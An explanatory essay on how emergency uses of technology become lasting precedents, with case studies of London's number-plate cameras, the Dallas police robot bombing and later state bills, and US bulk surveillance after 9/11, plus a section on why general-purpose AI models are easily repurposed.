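# How emergency improvisations with technology become lasting precedents for the use of AI

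## What an emergency improvisation is and how it can become a precedent

Emergency repurposing means using a tool already in service for something outside its intended purpose during a crisis. The intended purpose is the use for which the maker says it designed, tested and approved the tool. In 2016, for example, police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb-disposal robot. A fire crew that turns its hoses on rioters is also repurposing its equipment, but a crew that drives its engine to an exceptionally large fire is using it for its ordinary job.

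Some emergency improvisations end with the crisis, but others become precedents, which later users copy or cite as a reason to do the same thing.

### Planned powers and function creep

Governments plan some emergency powers in advance. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, for example, lets ministers issue temporary regulations in an emergency, and Parliament debated the limits on those regulations before anyone needed them. When people improvise, they act first and look for limits afterwards, by which time the improvised use has a record and probably some defenders.

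Function creep is the gradual spread of a system or its data to purposes beyond the original one, and it can happen without a crisis. Hundreds of publications a year use the term, but according to *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021), nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. The "proper activity" is what the system is rightly for. The change is "imperceptibly transformative" because each step looks like a little more of the same, but the result is a different kind of system. It is "contestable" because people should debate a change of kind, and the small steps never prompted that debate. On this account, people who complain of function creep are asking for that debate.

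An emergency improvisation is usually abrupt and often visible to everyone. But it can also lead to slower change, when a use of technology introduced suddenly during a crisis gradually expands afterwards.

### Three senses of precedent

In the first, legal sense of precedent, a court finds a use lawful and other users rely on the ruling. In 2026 the High Court in London rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that experts expected more deployment as a result. That case did not arise from an emergency, but a ruling on an emergency use can have the same effect.

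A precedent can also be an organisation's rule or habit, formed when someone writes the use into a manual or staff do it again because it worked last time. The third kind is a product feature that a supplier makes from the improvisation and sells to others. The next customer may never have heard of the emergency and doesn't need to cite it, because the supplier now lists the use as an intended purpose.

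Governments also cite earlier measures to justify new laws. In Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi traces Swedish surveillance law back to a 1973 act. The act let police tap the phones of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not. It usually affected no more than three people a year. After the murder of prime minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending such measures to other people and called further exceptions "out of the question". A second inquiry reached a similar view in 1989. In 2007, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the bombings in Madrid and London, the government proposed much wider preventive surveillance and cited the 1973 act to show that the idea had a precedent. Naarttijärvi considers this a very selective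 reading of the history, since legislators in the 1970s had accepted the act only because it affected so few people.

Naarttijärvi also describes a less visible change, the "safeguard rollback", in which the protections around a power weaken while its purpose stays the same. An improvised use can therefore expand without gaining a new purpose.

### From crisis to routine

The path from improvisation to accepted practice has six stages, and it can break off at any of them.

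1. A crisis begins, and the usual means are too slow or do not exist. If ordinary tools cope, nothing further happens.
2. Someone notices a tool at hand with spare capability, meaning that it can do more than its present job requires. The owner or supplier can refuse to lend it.
3. People put the tool to a use nobody planned. It may fail, and a conspicuous failure gives later users little to copy.
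4. After-the-fact approval follows: a court, minister or manager decides, once the use has happened, that it was lawful or acceptable. Any of them can say no, or say yes for this occasion only.
5. The use becomes routine, with staff, a budget and a data connection of its own. An expiry date can end it here, and so can a cancelled contract or a technical fault.
6. The use spreads to other users or other purposes, unless someone insists on a fresh decision for each extension and is prepared to refuse.

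Many critics think the matter is settled at the fifth stage. Nona Mamulashvili, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, argues in an opinion piece that agencies build new data capabilities into their budgets and workflows, after which the case for keeping them shifts from necessity to efficiency. That mechanism is plausible, but Mamulashvili's stronger claim, that temporary measures "almost never" disappear, would need a count of cases to support it, which the piece does not offer.

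Real cases skip stages or take them out of order. The history of number-plate cameras in London does both.

### Number plates in London, 1993 to 2026

On 24 April 1993 the IRA exploded a one-tonne lorry bomb in Bishopsgate, in the City of London, the capital's financial district. The bomb killed a news photographer and injured 44 people, according to the London Museum. Another large bomb had hit the City a year earlier. In July 1993 the police closed 18 roads into the district and set up eight checkpoints. The Independent's *Ring of steel makes a rusty start* described an "experimental scheme" that would run for six months to a year, and reported that officers waved most vehicles through on the first day.

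The "ring of steel" was still there ten years later, and by then it had cameras that read number plates automatically and checked them against police databases. The City of London Police date the cameras to 1997. However, *UK: Anti-terrorist camera system*, a note published that year by the civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, dates them to 1993, which would make them part of the original response to the bombs. The note also reports that the system checked 10,000 vehicles an hour at peak times and that police were already using it against crime in general, so its purpose had widened by 1997 at the latest.

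The City's cameras showed the police how useful a plate reader could be, but they were security equipment from the start, so they were not repurposed. A much larger set of cameras arrived on 17 February 2003, when London began charging drivers £5 to enter the city centre. Statewatch's *Surveillance role for traffic cameras* reported 688 of them around the edge of the zone, matching plates against payments. These cameras could collect more than the charge required. They ran day and night, although the charge applied only at busy times, and they had to read every plate to find the drivers who had not paid, so they also registered where everyone else went.

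The police use may have been planned. Statewatch, drawing on newspaper reports, wrote that the security service MI5 and the Metropolitan Police had secretly helped to develop the system since September 2001. The official record begins later but also suggests planning. According to the Metropolitan Police Service's *Fifth Annual Report to the Home Secretary*, the force and Transport for London (TfL), the public body that manages the cameras, agreed as early as 2004 that handing over the data for national security would be in the public interest. But TfL would not do so until a cabinet minister had signed a certificate confirming an exemption from data protection law. Until 2007, officers who wanted the data had to apply case by case.

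At the end of June 2007 police found car bombs in two Mercedes cars in central London. They are believed to have used the congestion-charge cameras to trace the cars' routes, which is the closest this history comes to a true improvisation. On 4 July the Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, signed the certificate that let anti-terror officers watch the feed from about 1,500 cameras live, as BBC News' *Met given real time c-charge data* (2007) reported. The Home Office acknowledged that talks about wider access had begun before the bombs, so the idea did not come from the crisis. At most, the crisis affected when access was granted, and the dates alone don't prove that it did.

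The approval let officers use the live data for national security but "not to fight ordinary crime", and the force had to report every year to the Home Secretary and to the data protection regulator. The day after the BBC's report, the security technologist Bruce Schneier predicted in *Function Creep in London Congestion-Charge Cameras* (2007) that exceptions for more routine police work would soon follow.

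The limit held for some years. In July 2011 the Home Secretary extended the certificate to the cameras of the Low Emission Zone, a charging scheme for polluting vehicles, but the Home Office again specified "national security purposes only". The police report for 2012 records no complaints, no new challenges and no requests from drivers for their own data. Censors blacked out much of the rest of the report, so an outsider cannot tell from it how useful the data had been.

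The change of purpose came without a new emergency. Boris Johnson, then mayor, promised in a 2012 election manifesto to let the police use the cameras for ordinary policing, and the argument was largely about money. The Mayor of London's *MD1439 Delegation to Transport for London (TfL)* puts the cost of an equivalent police network at £32 million, plus £4.6 million a year to run it. Eight in ten Londoners polled supported the plan. About half of them thought the police already had full access, which suggests that many people did not see the proposal as a change.

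TfL had no legal power to share the feed for this purpose, so in January 2015 Johnson delegated to it a mayoral power to promote "social development", on the grounds that catching criminals promotes such development. TfL's *Road User Charging* describes the result as "an expansion of a pre-existing arrangement", meaning the 2007 one. Professional Security quoted the deputy mayor for policing as saying the cameras would strengthen the capital's "digital ring of steel". Both the name of the 1993 cordon and the practice had survived. Schneier's prediction had taken seven and a half years to come true.

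When TfL upgraded its cameras at more than 700 sites in 2021, the police lost direct access to nearly all of them. The Metropolitan Police Service's *DPIA relating to the re-integration of TfL data feeds* (2025) attributes the loss to technical challenges and governance issues. (A DPIA, or data protection impact assessment, reviews privacy risks.) The cameras had supplied 75 to 80 per cent of the force's number plate readings in London. Police regained access to some of them for the late Queen's funeral and the King's coronation, but otherwise did without them.

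A new mayor, Sadiq Khan, had meanwhile approved wider police access. The Mayor of London's *MD2977 Delegation to TfL to grant ANPRC data access to MPS*, signed in May 2022, let police receive photographs of vehicles as well as plate numbers. They could also ask for access to newer cameras, including those of future charging schemes, if they first showed that each extension was necessary and proportionate. In *Legal challenge over Met surveillance*, Siân Berry (2022) announced a court challenge, objecting that Khan had not consulted Londoners.

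The 2025 assessment shows how an organisation's own precedent works. It measures the effect on privacy against the situation before 2021, when the police had the data, and finds the effect limited. Measured against the three years without the feed, the same step would look much larger. The assessment also gives independent reasons for restoring the feed, including terrorism and violent crime, and the request covers only the cameras the police had before. Thomas Turrell's *Use ULEZ cameras to tackle car theft, City Hall Conservatives say* (2026) reports a London Assembly member's complaint in February 2026 that police still could not see live footage from the cameras of the Ultra Low Emission Zone, a later scheme. The complaint does not establish whether the older congestion-charge feed has been restored.

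Critics see in such histories a pattern often called the ratchet effect, in which powers expanded in a crisis shrink afterwards, but not back to where they were. The example of one city's cameras cannot show that this happens generally, and the claim needs testing against cases in which the emergency use ended.

### Why AI systems fit the pattern easily

Physical and legal obstacles caused much of the delay in the London case. Engineers had to link two organisations' computers, and the link failed when one side changed its equipment. The police budgeted £51,000 for road signs at 332 sites. TfL owned the data, so it could insist on a minister's signature. A general-purpose AI model removes many of these obstacles.

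A large language model, which generates text in reply to written instructions, can do many tasks. Given a medical record, it can summarise it, translate it or suggest who should get treatment first, whereas a number-plate reader can do nothing useful with the record. The model can do far more than it is used for in any one job, and nobody has a full list of its capabilities. This also makes repurposing harder to define. If the maker states the intended purpose as "general assistance", almost no use counts as repurposing on paper. It is then more useful to ask which uses the maker tested and which it prohibits in its usage policy, the terms customers must follow when using the product.

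Putting a model to a new use also takes only new instructions. An official who has access to a model for drafting letters can ask it to rank evacuation routes by typing a different sentence. Nobody has to approve a purchase or lay a cable, so the occasions when someone might have objected never arise. The model will usually produce a fluent answer whether or not anyone has tested it on that kind of question. The improvisation can therefore look successful on the day even if the answer was poor, and people copy what appears to have worked.

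A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change, restrict or withdraw it remotely, within hours and for every customer at once. It can therefore stop an emergency use, which the maker of a robot or a camera can seldom do after the sale. It can also loosen its terms during a crisis, and so approve a use without any court or minister taking part. If it updates the model for unrelated reasons, emergency workers may find that the system behaves differently from the one they tried the week before. The supplier loses this control once a customer downloads the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and runs the model on its own machines. The supplier can still publish new terms, but it cannot change that copy or shut it off.

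## A single improvised act judged afterwards: police robots and force

### The standoff in Dallas

On the night of 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on police officers at a protest in Dallas against police shootings, killing five and wounding seven. Officers cornered him in an El Centro College building and exchanged gunfire with him during a standoff that lasted hours. When a negotiator tried to persuade him to surrender, Johnson replied that he wanted to kill officers, that they would eventually find explosives and that "the end is coming", according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*.

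The police chief, David Brown, ordered his tactical unit to find a way of stopping Johnson without putting more officers in danger. The unit chose its bomb-disposal robot, a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, which has a camera and an arm that can lift up to 145 pounds. Police normally use such robots to look around crime scenes, help in hostage negotiations and defuse bombs, though some had already fitted them with tear gas or with flash and smoke grenades. Early on 8 July the Dallas officers used their robot to place a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, behind a wall next to Johnson, and the explosion killed him.

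Officers controlled the Andros remotely throughout, deciding where to put the charge and when to set it off. No software selected a target, so the case is of little use in predicting how courts would treat a machine that did. Police robots vary a good deal in how much they can do without a human, as the legal survey *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) points out.

According to KFYO's *Grand jury clears Dallas police in 2016 sniper shooting*, Brown said shortly afterwards that he had made the decision himself, because negotiations had failed and he wanted to end the continued threat to officers. FOX 5 Atlanta's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper* instead reports that the command staff agreed to the plan. In both accounts, the decision was made within the police department.

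On 31 January 2018, almost nineteen months later, the district attorney announced that a grand jury had declined to charge the officers. A grand jury is a panel of citizens who hear evidence in private and decide whether to bring criminal charges. In CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*, the district attorney noted that every police shooting in the county has to go before a grand jury, so the robot was not the reason for the hearing. KERA News (2018) reported that the public still could not see the ballistic reports or the transcripts of the negotiations.

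### How US courts judge police force

The grand jury had to consider criminal charges under Texas law. When someone sues the police instead, US courts apply the Fourth Amendment to the constitution, which forbids unreasonable seizures. Killing a suspect counts as a seizure. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Graham v. Connor* (1989), and a judge who applies it goes through roughly these steps:

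1. How serious was the crime that the police suspected?
2. Did the person pose an immediate threat to the officers or to anyone else?
3. Was the person resisting arrest or trying to escape?
4. Given all this, would a reasonable officer on the scene, knowing only what the officers knew then, have thought this amount of force justified?

The second step matters most for deadly force. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to believe the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), it added that judges must consider the whole encounter, not only the final moment of danger.

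The legal test for police force does not include the tool used. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), a deputy had ended a chase by ramming the suspect's car with a patrol car, which is not built as a weapon. The Court asked only whether the ramming was reasonable given the danger to other people on the road. One expert in the Congressional Research Service briefing states the principle: "The circumstances that justify lethal force justify lethal force in essentially every form."

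On the published facts, the Dallas police had a strong case that they acted reasonably. Johnson had killed five people, was still shooting and had refused to surrender. But a court ruling in their favour would cover only those facts. It would not settle whether a department may keep explosives ready for its robot, who must authorise their use, how sure the operator must be about who is behind the wall, or what officers must try first.

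Most disputes also end before a court gets that far. Grand juries do not publish reasons. In civil suits, officers can claim qualified immunity, which protects them unless earlier law had clearly established that such conduct was unlawful. Judges may accept this defence without deciding whether the conduct was lawful. This tends to favour the first officers to use a new tactic, since there are few earlier rulings against it. If judges keep accepting the defence on that ground, the tactic's legality can remain unsettled for a long time.

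### Does distance weaken the case for killing?

Legal commentators disagreed about Dallas within days. Ryan Calo, a specialist in robotics law at the University of Washington, saw no legal difficulty, because officers who face a continuing lethal threat do not have to expose themselves to it. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, questioned how courts would apply the usual standard for deadly force, which requires an immediate danger to the officer or someone else, when only a robot is near the suspect. She wanted rules in place before the next case. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) accepted that the choice of weapon does not decide whether a killing is lawful, but he worried that police would overuse an easy method that carried little risk for them.

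Against Joh's argument, another expert in the congressional briefing notes that a police sniper also kills from a distance. The comparison is fair up to a point. A sniper who shoots a hostage-taker is in no personal danger, and the shot is lawful because the hostage is in danger. Distance alone therefore cannot make a killing unlawful, and its lawfulness depends on whether the suspect could still harm anyone.

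That is hard for outsiders to judge in the Dallas case. Perhaps officers could have held their positions safely until morning, or perhaps Johnson's talk of explosives made waiting dangerous. Brown's reported reason was a "continued" threat, which is not quite the same as an immediate one. The negotiation transcripts might show which description was more accurate, but the public has not seen them.

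The argument from distance is stronger for future standoffs. A robot that can carry a bomb to a suspect can also carry a camera, a telephone or tear gas, and officers who can wait in safety have less reason to kill the suspect immediately. This may not change many verdicts, because US courts do not generally require police to choose the least harmful option. But a statute or a police department's own rules can require it.

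### What happened after Dallas

Maine state police used a similar tactic two years later. In June 2018 they ended a 20-hour standoff in Dixmont with Michael Grendell, who had been firing from inside his house, by sending in a robot and detonating an explosive. Bangor Daily News' *The aftermath of Maine police exploding a man's house* (2018) reports that only the asphalt roof remained where the house had stood. Grendell survived the blast. Police said he then picked up a firearm, and they shot him in the face and torso, but he survived. The newspaper named Dallas as the apparent first such case in the country, though it is unclear whether the Maine officers had Dallas in mind.

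Grendell sued 18 members of the state police and an official of the attorney general's office. He wanted a federal court to bar the force from bombing or shooting anyone else, according to Bangor Daily News' *Police blew up his house and shot him* (2019). The case settled in November 2020 for $400,000, the most that state law allowed. The settlement did not decide whether the police had broken the law, so the courts had now dealt with two robot bombs without producing a rule about either.

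No US police force seems to have killed anyone with a robot since Dallas. In December 2022, an ACLU commentary in Common Dreams (2022) called the Dallas killing the country's "first and only robot use of deadly force". That is true of deaths, but the Maine explosion could easily have caused one. The evidence for later years is indirect. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called for a ban on armed police robots in June 2026, it did not mention a second killing, which would have been its best argument.

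Police have so far used the tactic sparingly, probably mainly because standoffs as extreme as the one in Dallas are rare. Lack of equipment cannot be the reason. The Department of Defense gave police 479 bomb-disposal robots under a single programme between 2006 and 2014, and many departments could have copied Dallas within a day. In 2016 some police officials feared that they would, while other experts thought the circumstances were so unusual that police would rarely use the tactic.

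Dallas therefore set a weak precedent. A chief who wants to do the same can point to officers who did it and faced no charges, and that may well make the decision easier. But the approval did not make the tactic routine, with trained staff and a budget, as happened with London's number-plate cameras. The tactic remains an option, and whether police may use it depends on the rules that legislators and city councils write.

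### San Francisco writes it down, and crosses it out

A California law that took effect in 2022 requires police to get approval from their local elected body, at a public meeting, for a written policy on their military equipment, which includes remote-controlled ground vehicles and drones. Departments must also report each year on how they used this equipment, and the Sacramento Police Department's *Annual Military Equipment Use Report* (2026) is 134 pages long. The law made cities describe, outside any crisis, what the bomb robots they already owned were for.

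San Francisco's first draft did not mention deadly force by robots. Aaron Peskin, a member of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, added a sentence prohibiting any use of robots as force against a person. The police department replaced it with permission to use robots to kill. *San Francisco police department robots deadly force* (TechYes, 2022) reports that Peskin accepted the change because there might be situations in which lethal force was the only option.

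The board approved the policy on 29 November 2022. The Associated Press report, *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022), noted that Dallas police had been the first to kill a suspect with a robot. The policy reserved deadly force for extreme situations, so supporters could present it as preparation for another case like Dallas. Its rules on when officers could bring the robots along were much looser. EFF had warned before the vote that equipment bought for extreme circumstances tends to end up in everyday use. Reason's *San Francisco Votes To Allow Killer Robots* quoted EFF's objection that police could take armed robots to every arrest and warrant search. The magazine added that police can describe all sorts of situations as threats to life.

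Civil liberties groups protested, and a week later San Francisco's board reversed itself and banned deadly force by robots. According to EFF, the city was the first to change its policy to ban it.

The Policing Project's *Accountability*, part of a model policy for police robots, recommends that regulation, rather than individual officers, determine what the robots may do. San Francisco's experience mostly supports that advice. The board could change its mind within a week because the argument took place before anyone had used the power. But the episode also shows a risk in asking for a rule, since the San Francisco police nearly got broader permission than the Dallas police had ever claimed.

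### The state bills

In 2024, both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed Assembly Bill 2681, by Akilah Weber. The bill would have made it illegal to make, sell or operate a robot with a weapon on it, with no exception for police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after late opposition that left Weber feeling "blindsided", as DroneXL's *California governor vetoes ban on armed police drones* (2024) reports.

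Newsom wanted to protect a different use of robots from the one in Dallas, according to POLICE Magazine. Police sometimes send in robots with "less-lethal" weapons, such as tear gas, to drive armed suspects out of a building, so that officers don't have to go in themselves. The magazine remarked that his veto statement repeated the police lobby's argument for this practice almost word for word. But the bill covered every kind of weapon, so the veto also left robot bombs without a statewide ban. Newsom could have asked for a narrower bill that banned only lethal force.

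The Massachusetts bill of 2026 has gone further than most, but it was not law at last report. The House passed it 155 to 1 on 20 May, and it went to the Senate's budget committee the next day. The formal session ended on 31 July. As of 2 September, LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026), which tracks state bills, still showed no Senate action.

Accounts of what the bill allows police to do are looser than its wording. According to the Daily Hampshire Gazette, police could still use weaponised robots against imminent threats, and the law firm Mintz, in *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, describes the exception in much the same way. The text, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), is narrower. It bans robots with weapons, including explosives, and lets police operate them for only three purposes:

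- to destroy, defuse or dispose of explosives;
- to destroy property "when there is an imminent threat of death or serious bodily injury";
- to test the machines and train for these uses.

There is no exception for force against people. On a plain reading, an officer who repeated the Dallas killing in Massachusetts would commit a crime with a minimum sentence of 18 months. The exception for property is less clear. The Maine police, who destroyed a house while its owner was a threat, could probably have relied on it. A defence lawyer might even invoke the exception if police set off an explosive against a wall with a gunman on the other side. To exclude that argument, legislators would need to say that the property must be empty, or that police may not use its destruction to injure anyone.

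The reporting rules would fill a gap that the Dallas case exposed. Every quarter, police would have to record each use of an armed robot, with its target, its objective and the exception that permitted it, and the state would publish the records once a year. Anyone harmed by a violation could also sue. Outsiders would then know how many cases there were, though these measures would not produce a general rule from a single case.

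Other proposals differ mainly in whether they cover the police. A New York State bill would bar civilians from arming robots but exempt police, while a Montana bill would cover both, as Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reports. In New York City, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced an "Asimov Act" on 30 April 2026 that would stop the city's police from deploying armed robots (Thompson and Yancey-Bragg, 2026, *NYC bill would ban NYPD use of armed robots in policing*).

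### The robot makers' pledge and what EFF wants

Some manufacturers want a ban as well. In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, Unitree and several other companies signed an open letter pledging not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. Boston Dynamics, whose four-legged robot several police forces use, has said it will revoke the licence of any customer who arms one, according to the ACLU of Florida. The company also testified for the Massachusetts legislation in July 2025 (Wessling, 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*). Its own statement objects to "makeshift efforts" to weaponise such robots, a description that fits what happened in Dallas.

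A pledge binds only the companies that sign it. Northrop Grumman, which made the Dallas robot, is not among the signatories that Mintz lists, and Ghost Robotics has built a robot dog with a rifle for the military. Companies can also change their positions. In June 2026 Adam Bry, the head of Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, said the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming them. EFF concluded that Skydio would not restrict its customers at all. Bry was answering a question about the military, so EFF's conclusion goes further than his answer, but EFF is right that in much of the United States, whether police arm a drone depends more on a supplier's policy than on legislation.

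The proposals EFF published that June go beyond San Francisco's ban. EFF wants laws that cover both flying drones and ground robots, forbid any bodily harm, including harm from pepper spray, rubber bullets and tasers, and stop cities from buying armed machines. In November, EFF's *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) argued that Americans have no laws to protect them from armed police drones and robots. That claim is too sweeping, since eight states had barred police from using armed drones by the end of 2017, according to The Verge Today's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law*.

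Maine, one of the eight, provides good evidence for EFF's first demand. The state had already banned armed police drones when its officers blew up Grendell's house in 2018, but the ban did not cover the ground robot they used.

The demand that bans include less-lethal weapons is harder to assess. The ACLU of Massachusetts reports that North Dakota legislators began with a complete ban on armed drones, but a lobbyist had it changed at the last minute to let police use less-lethal weapons. EFF fears that such exceptions make armed machines seem normal. It also notes that a company planning to test drones against school shooters in Georgia and Florida has mostly demonstrated them on stationary mannequins. The best argument for the exceptions is Newsom's example of the barricaded gunman. Neither EFF nor Newsom offers figures on how often these machines prevent or cause injuries, so legislators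 have to choose largely on principle.

### A magnet in Sacramento

On 18 June 2026, sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County, California, surrounded a house where a man wanted for breaking parole was hiding. Witnesses had reportedly seen him with a gun earlier, and he did not answer negotiators. Deputies flew a drone inside and found him in a corner of the garage with a knife in his hand. They thought he was either playing dead or lying in wait. They attached a strong magnet to the drone, flew it up to his hand and pulled the knife away, as shown in a video described in CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*.

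This was also emergency repurposing, and it supports the argument that a robot can give police more time. Deputies had feared an ambush. By taking the knife, they learned that the man was in an altered state of consciousness, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). They then sent in a robot dog to clear debris and a police dog to seize him, and the police dog bit him. The injury was minor, but it is odd that deputies still used a police dog on a man who had not reacted to losing his knife.

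*Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home* reports that the sheriff's office praised the pilot's creativity and that officials called the act a "nationwide first". Even the Massachusetts bill would probably allow it, since a magnet is not designed to hurt anyone. Other departments can copy the method cheaply, and they have more reason to publicize it than the use of a bomb. But the suspect in the video was apparently unconscious. A man who is awake may grab the drone, shoot at it or lash out with the knife, and the next pilot cannot predict his reaction from one success in a garage.

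## Secret emergency programmes made lawful later: US bulk surveillance after 9/11

A grand jury considered the Dallas killing once, and no general rule followed. By contrast, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US ran a secret surveillance programme for years on the president's authority. Government lawyers, judges and Congress then gave most of it a legal basis, one part at a time.

### From presidential orders to court orders

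The National Security Agency's (NSA) job is to intercept foreign communications. It generally needed an order from a special court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) to tap a line inside the United States. Congress passed that act in 1978 after learning that the government had spied on civil rights activists and anti-war protesters, as Goitein (2026) recalled in Senate testimony.

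On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush directed the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, to use its capabilities in a new secret programme, according to a government release reposted in The Black Vault's *Department of Justice Collection Activities Authorized by President George W. Bush*. The programme, codenamed Stellar Wind, bypassed the court. The NSA intercepted calls and emails between the United States and other countries when it suspected a link to terrorism. It also collected records of phone calls and internet messages in bulk, including records of calls between Americans inside the country. This was a case of emergency repurposing, because equipment and staff meant for foreign targets were handling the records of ordinary Americans.

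The Justice Department drafted its first opinion on the programme's legality only after Bush had authorised it, according to a finding by government inspectors quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread on Warrantless Wiretapping IG Report* (2009). John Yoo, the lawyer who wrote the opinion, worked almost alone. Bush then renewed the authorisation about every 45 days.

By early 2004 new lawyers at the Justice Department had read Yoo's opinions and thought them badly flawed. Jack Goldsmith, who ran the office that advises the president on the law, and James Comey, the deputy attorney general, would not support the bulk collection of internet records. Comey was standing in for the attorney general, John Ashcroft, who was in intensive care. On the evening of 10 March two senior White House officials went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature, but he refused. Bush renewed the programme the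 next day. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. Bush then gave way, and the internet collection stopped later that month.

On 14 July 2004 the surveillance court approved the programme under a part of FISA written for devices that log the numbers dialled from a particular telephone. This allowed the NSA to resume collecting essentially the same data, so the revolt changed the programme's legal basis more than what it collected.

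The court later authorised the other parts of the programme. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed the warrantless wiretapping. The NSA's general counsel later told the agency's inspector general that one telephone company then became uneasy about handing over call records merely because the president asked. On 24 May 2006 the court ordered the companies to supply the records. In January 2007 it issued orders for the interception of calls and emails, and the last presidential authorisation expired on 1 February, according to Surf Wiki's *President's Surveillance Program*.

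### How nearly every call became "relevant"

The 2006 order on telephone records relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had passed weeks after the attacks. Section 215 let the FBI demand business records if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. An investigator might use it to get one suspect's phone bill or a hotel's guest list.

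To cover everyone's calls, the government reasoned as follows:

1. Terrorists' calls are somewhere among the companies' records, but nobody knows in advance which calls they are.
2. Analysts can find unknown contacts only by searching a complete set of records, going back several years.
3. The complete set is therefore relevant, even though almost every call in it is innocent.

The court accepted this argument and renewed the order about every 90 days. Each day, phone companies gave the NSA the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not the conversations, and the NSA kept the records for five years. In effect, the court moved the safeguard from collecting records to searching them. An analyst needed a reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to a terrorist group before looking it up.

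No judge of the court wrote a full opinion explaining this reading of Section 215 until August 2013. The *Guardian* had published one of the orders on 5 June, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it.

### From one number to a million

An approved search began with a suspect's number. The computer listed every number in contact with it, then every number in contact with those, then repeated the process once more. If each telephone has 100 contacts and no two telephones share any, the search reaches:

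- 100 numbers at the first step;
- 100 × 100 = 10,000 at the second;
- 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 at the third.

That makes 1,010,100 numbers from a single suspect. Stopping after two steps leaves 10,100, a reduction of 99 per cent.

In real networks, friends share contacts, which lowers the total, while a popular takeaway restaurant can connect thousands of strangers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, assumed 75 contacts per number instead of 100 and still estimated that a search would reach more than 420,000 numbers at the third step. The NSA searched from fewer than 300 numbers in 2012, but each search could reach hundreds of thousands of others. The results went into a separate database, which analysts could search again without showing suspicion of anyone.

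### What the phone records were worth

In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the programme.

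Three of the five members also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them. The statute let the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records, and did not provide for daily delivery of records that did not yet exist. The other two members thought the government's reading was reasonable, but all five wanted changes to the programme. In May 2015, a federal appeals court agreed with the majority that the statute did not authorise the programme.

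Congress ended the bulk collection the next month with the USA Freedom Act. Phone companies kept their own records, and the NSA had to obtain a court order for each starting number and could trace contacts only two steps from it. Even so, the agency received 534 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, under orders covering 40 targets.

The narrower programme did little better. According to the board's 2020 report, it cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI did not already have. The FBI checked one of those leads and dropped it, and opened an investigation based on the other. Telephone companies had also sent the NSA records it had no right to receive, so in 2018 the agency began deleting three years of data. It suspended the programme early in 2019, and the legal authority expired in March 2020.

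The emergency practice had therefore lasted more than 17 years in one form or another. For most of that time, nobody outside government could have assessed its value, and those inside had little reason to. *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (Office of Speaker Emerita Pelosi, 2009) reproduces a *New York Times* summary of an official review that had already found the original programme's effectiveness unclear.

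### Section 702 and the case for it

In spring 2007 a second judge of the surveillance court read FISA more strictly than the first had, and the NSA lost access to some foreign targets' calls and emails. Congress responded in August with the temporary Protect America Act, and on 10 July 2008 with the FISA Amendments Act, which created Section 702.

Under Section 702, the court approves rules for surveillance rather than individual targets. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching data. Once these are approved, agencies can target any foreigner believed to be abroad who is likely to have useful intelligence, and American companies must hand over that person's messages. If the target writes to an American, the agencies get those messages too, and can later search the collection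 for the American by name without a warrant.

The 2008 act also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their past help with Stellar Wind. It required five inspectors general to review the programme, which led to their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

The government's case for Section 702 is much stronger than its case for the phone records. Officials credit it with more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to Michigan Public (2026), but a briefing may cite a source without depending on it. The oversight board provided better evidence in July 2014, when it reported about 30 cases in which Section 702 had given the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots. In 2023 the board found that the programme "remains highly valuable to protect national security", as quoted in *FBI Section 702 query violations*.

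The board found in 2023 that agencies had not shown searches for information about Americans to be nearly as valuable as the programme overall, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). The board had warned in 2014 that these searches, together with the unknown number of Americans' messages collected, brought the programme close to the limits of the constitution.

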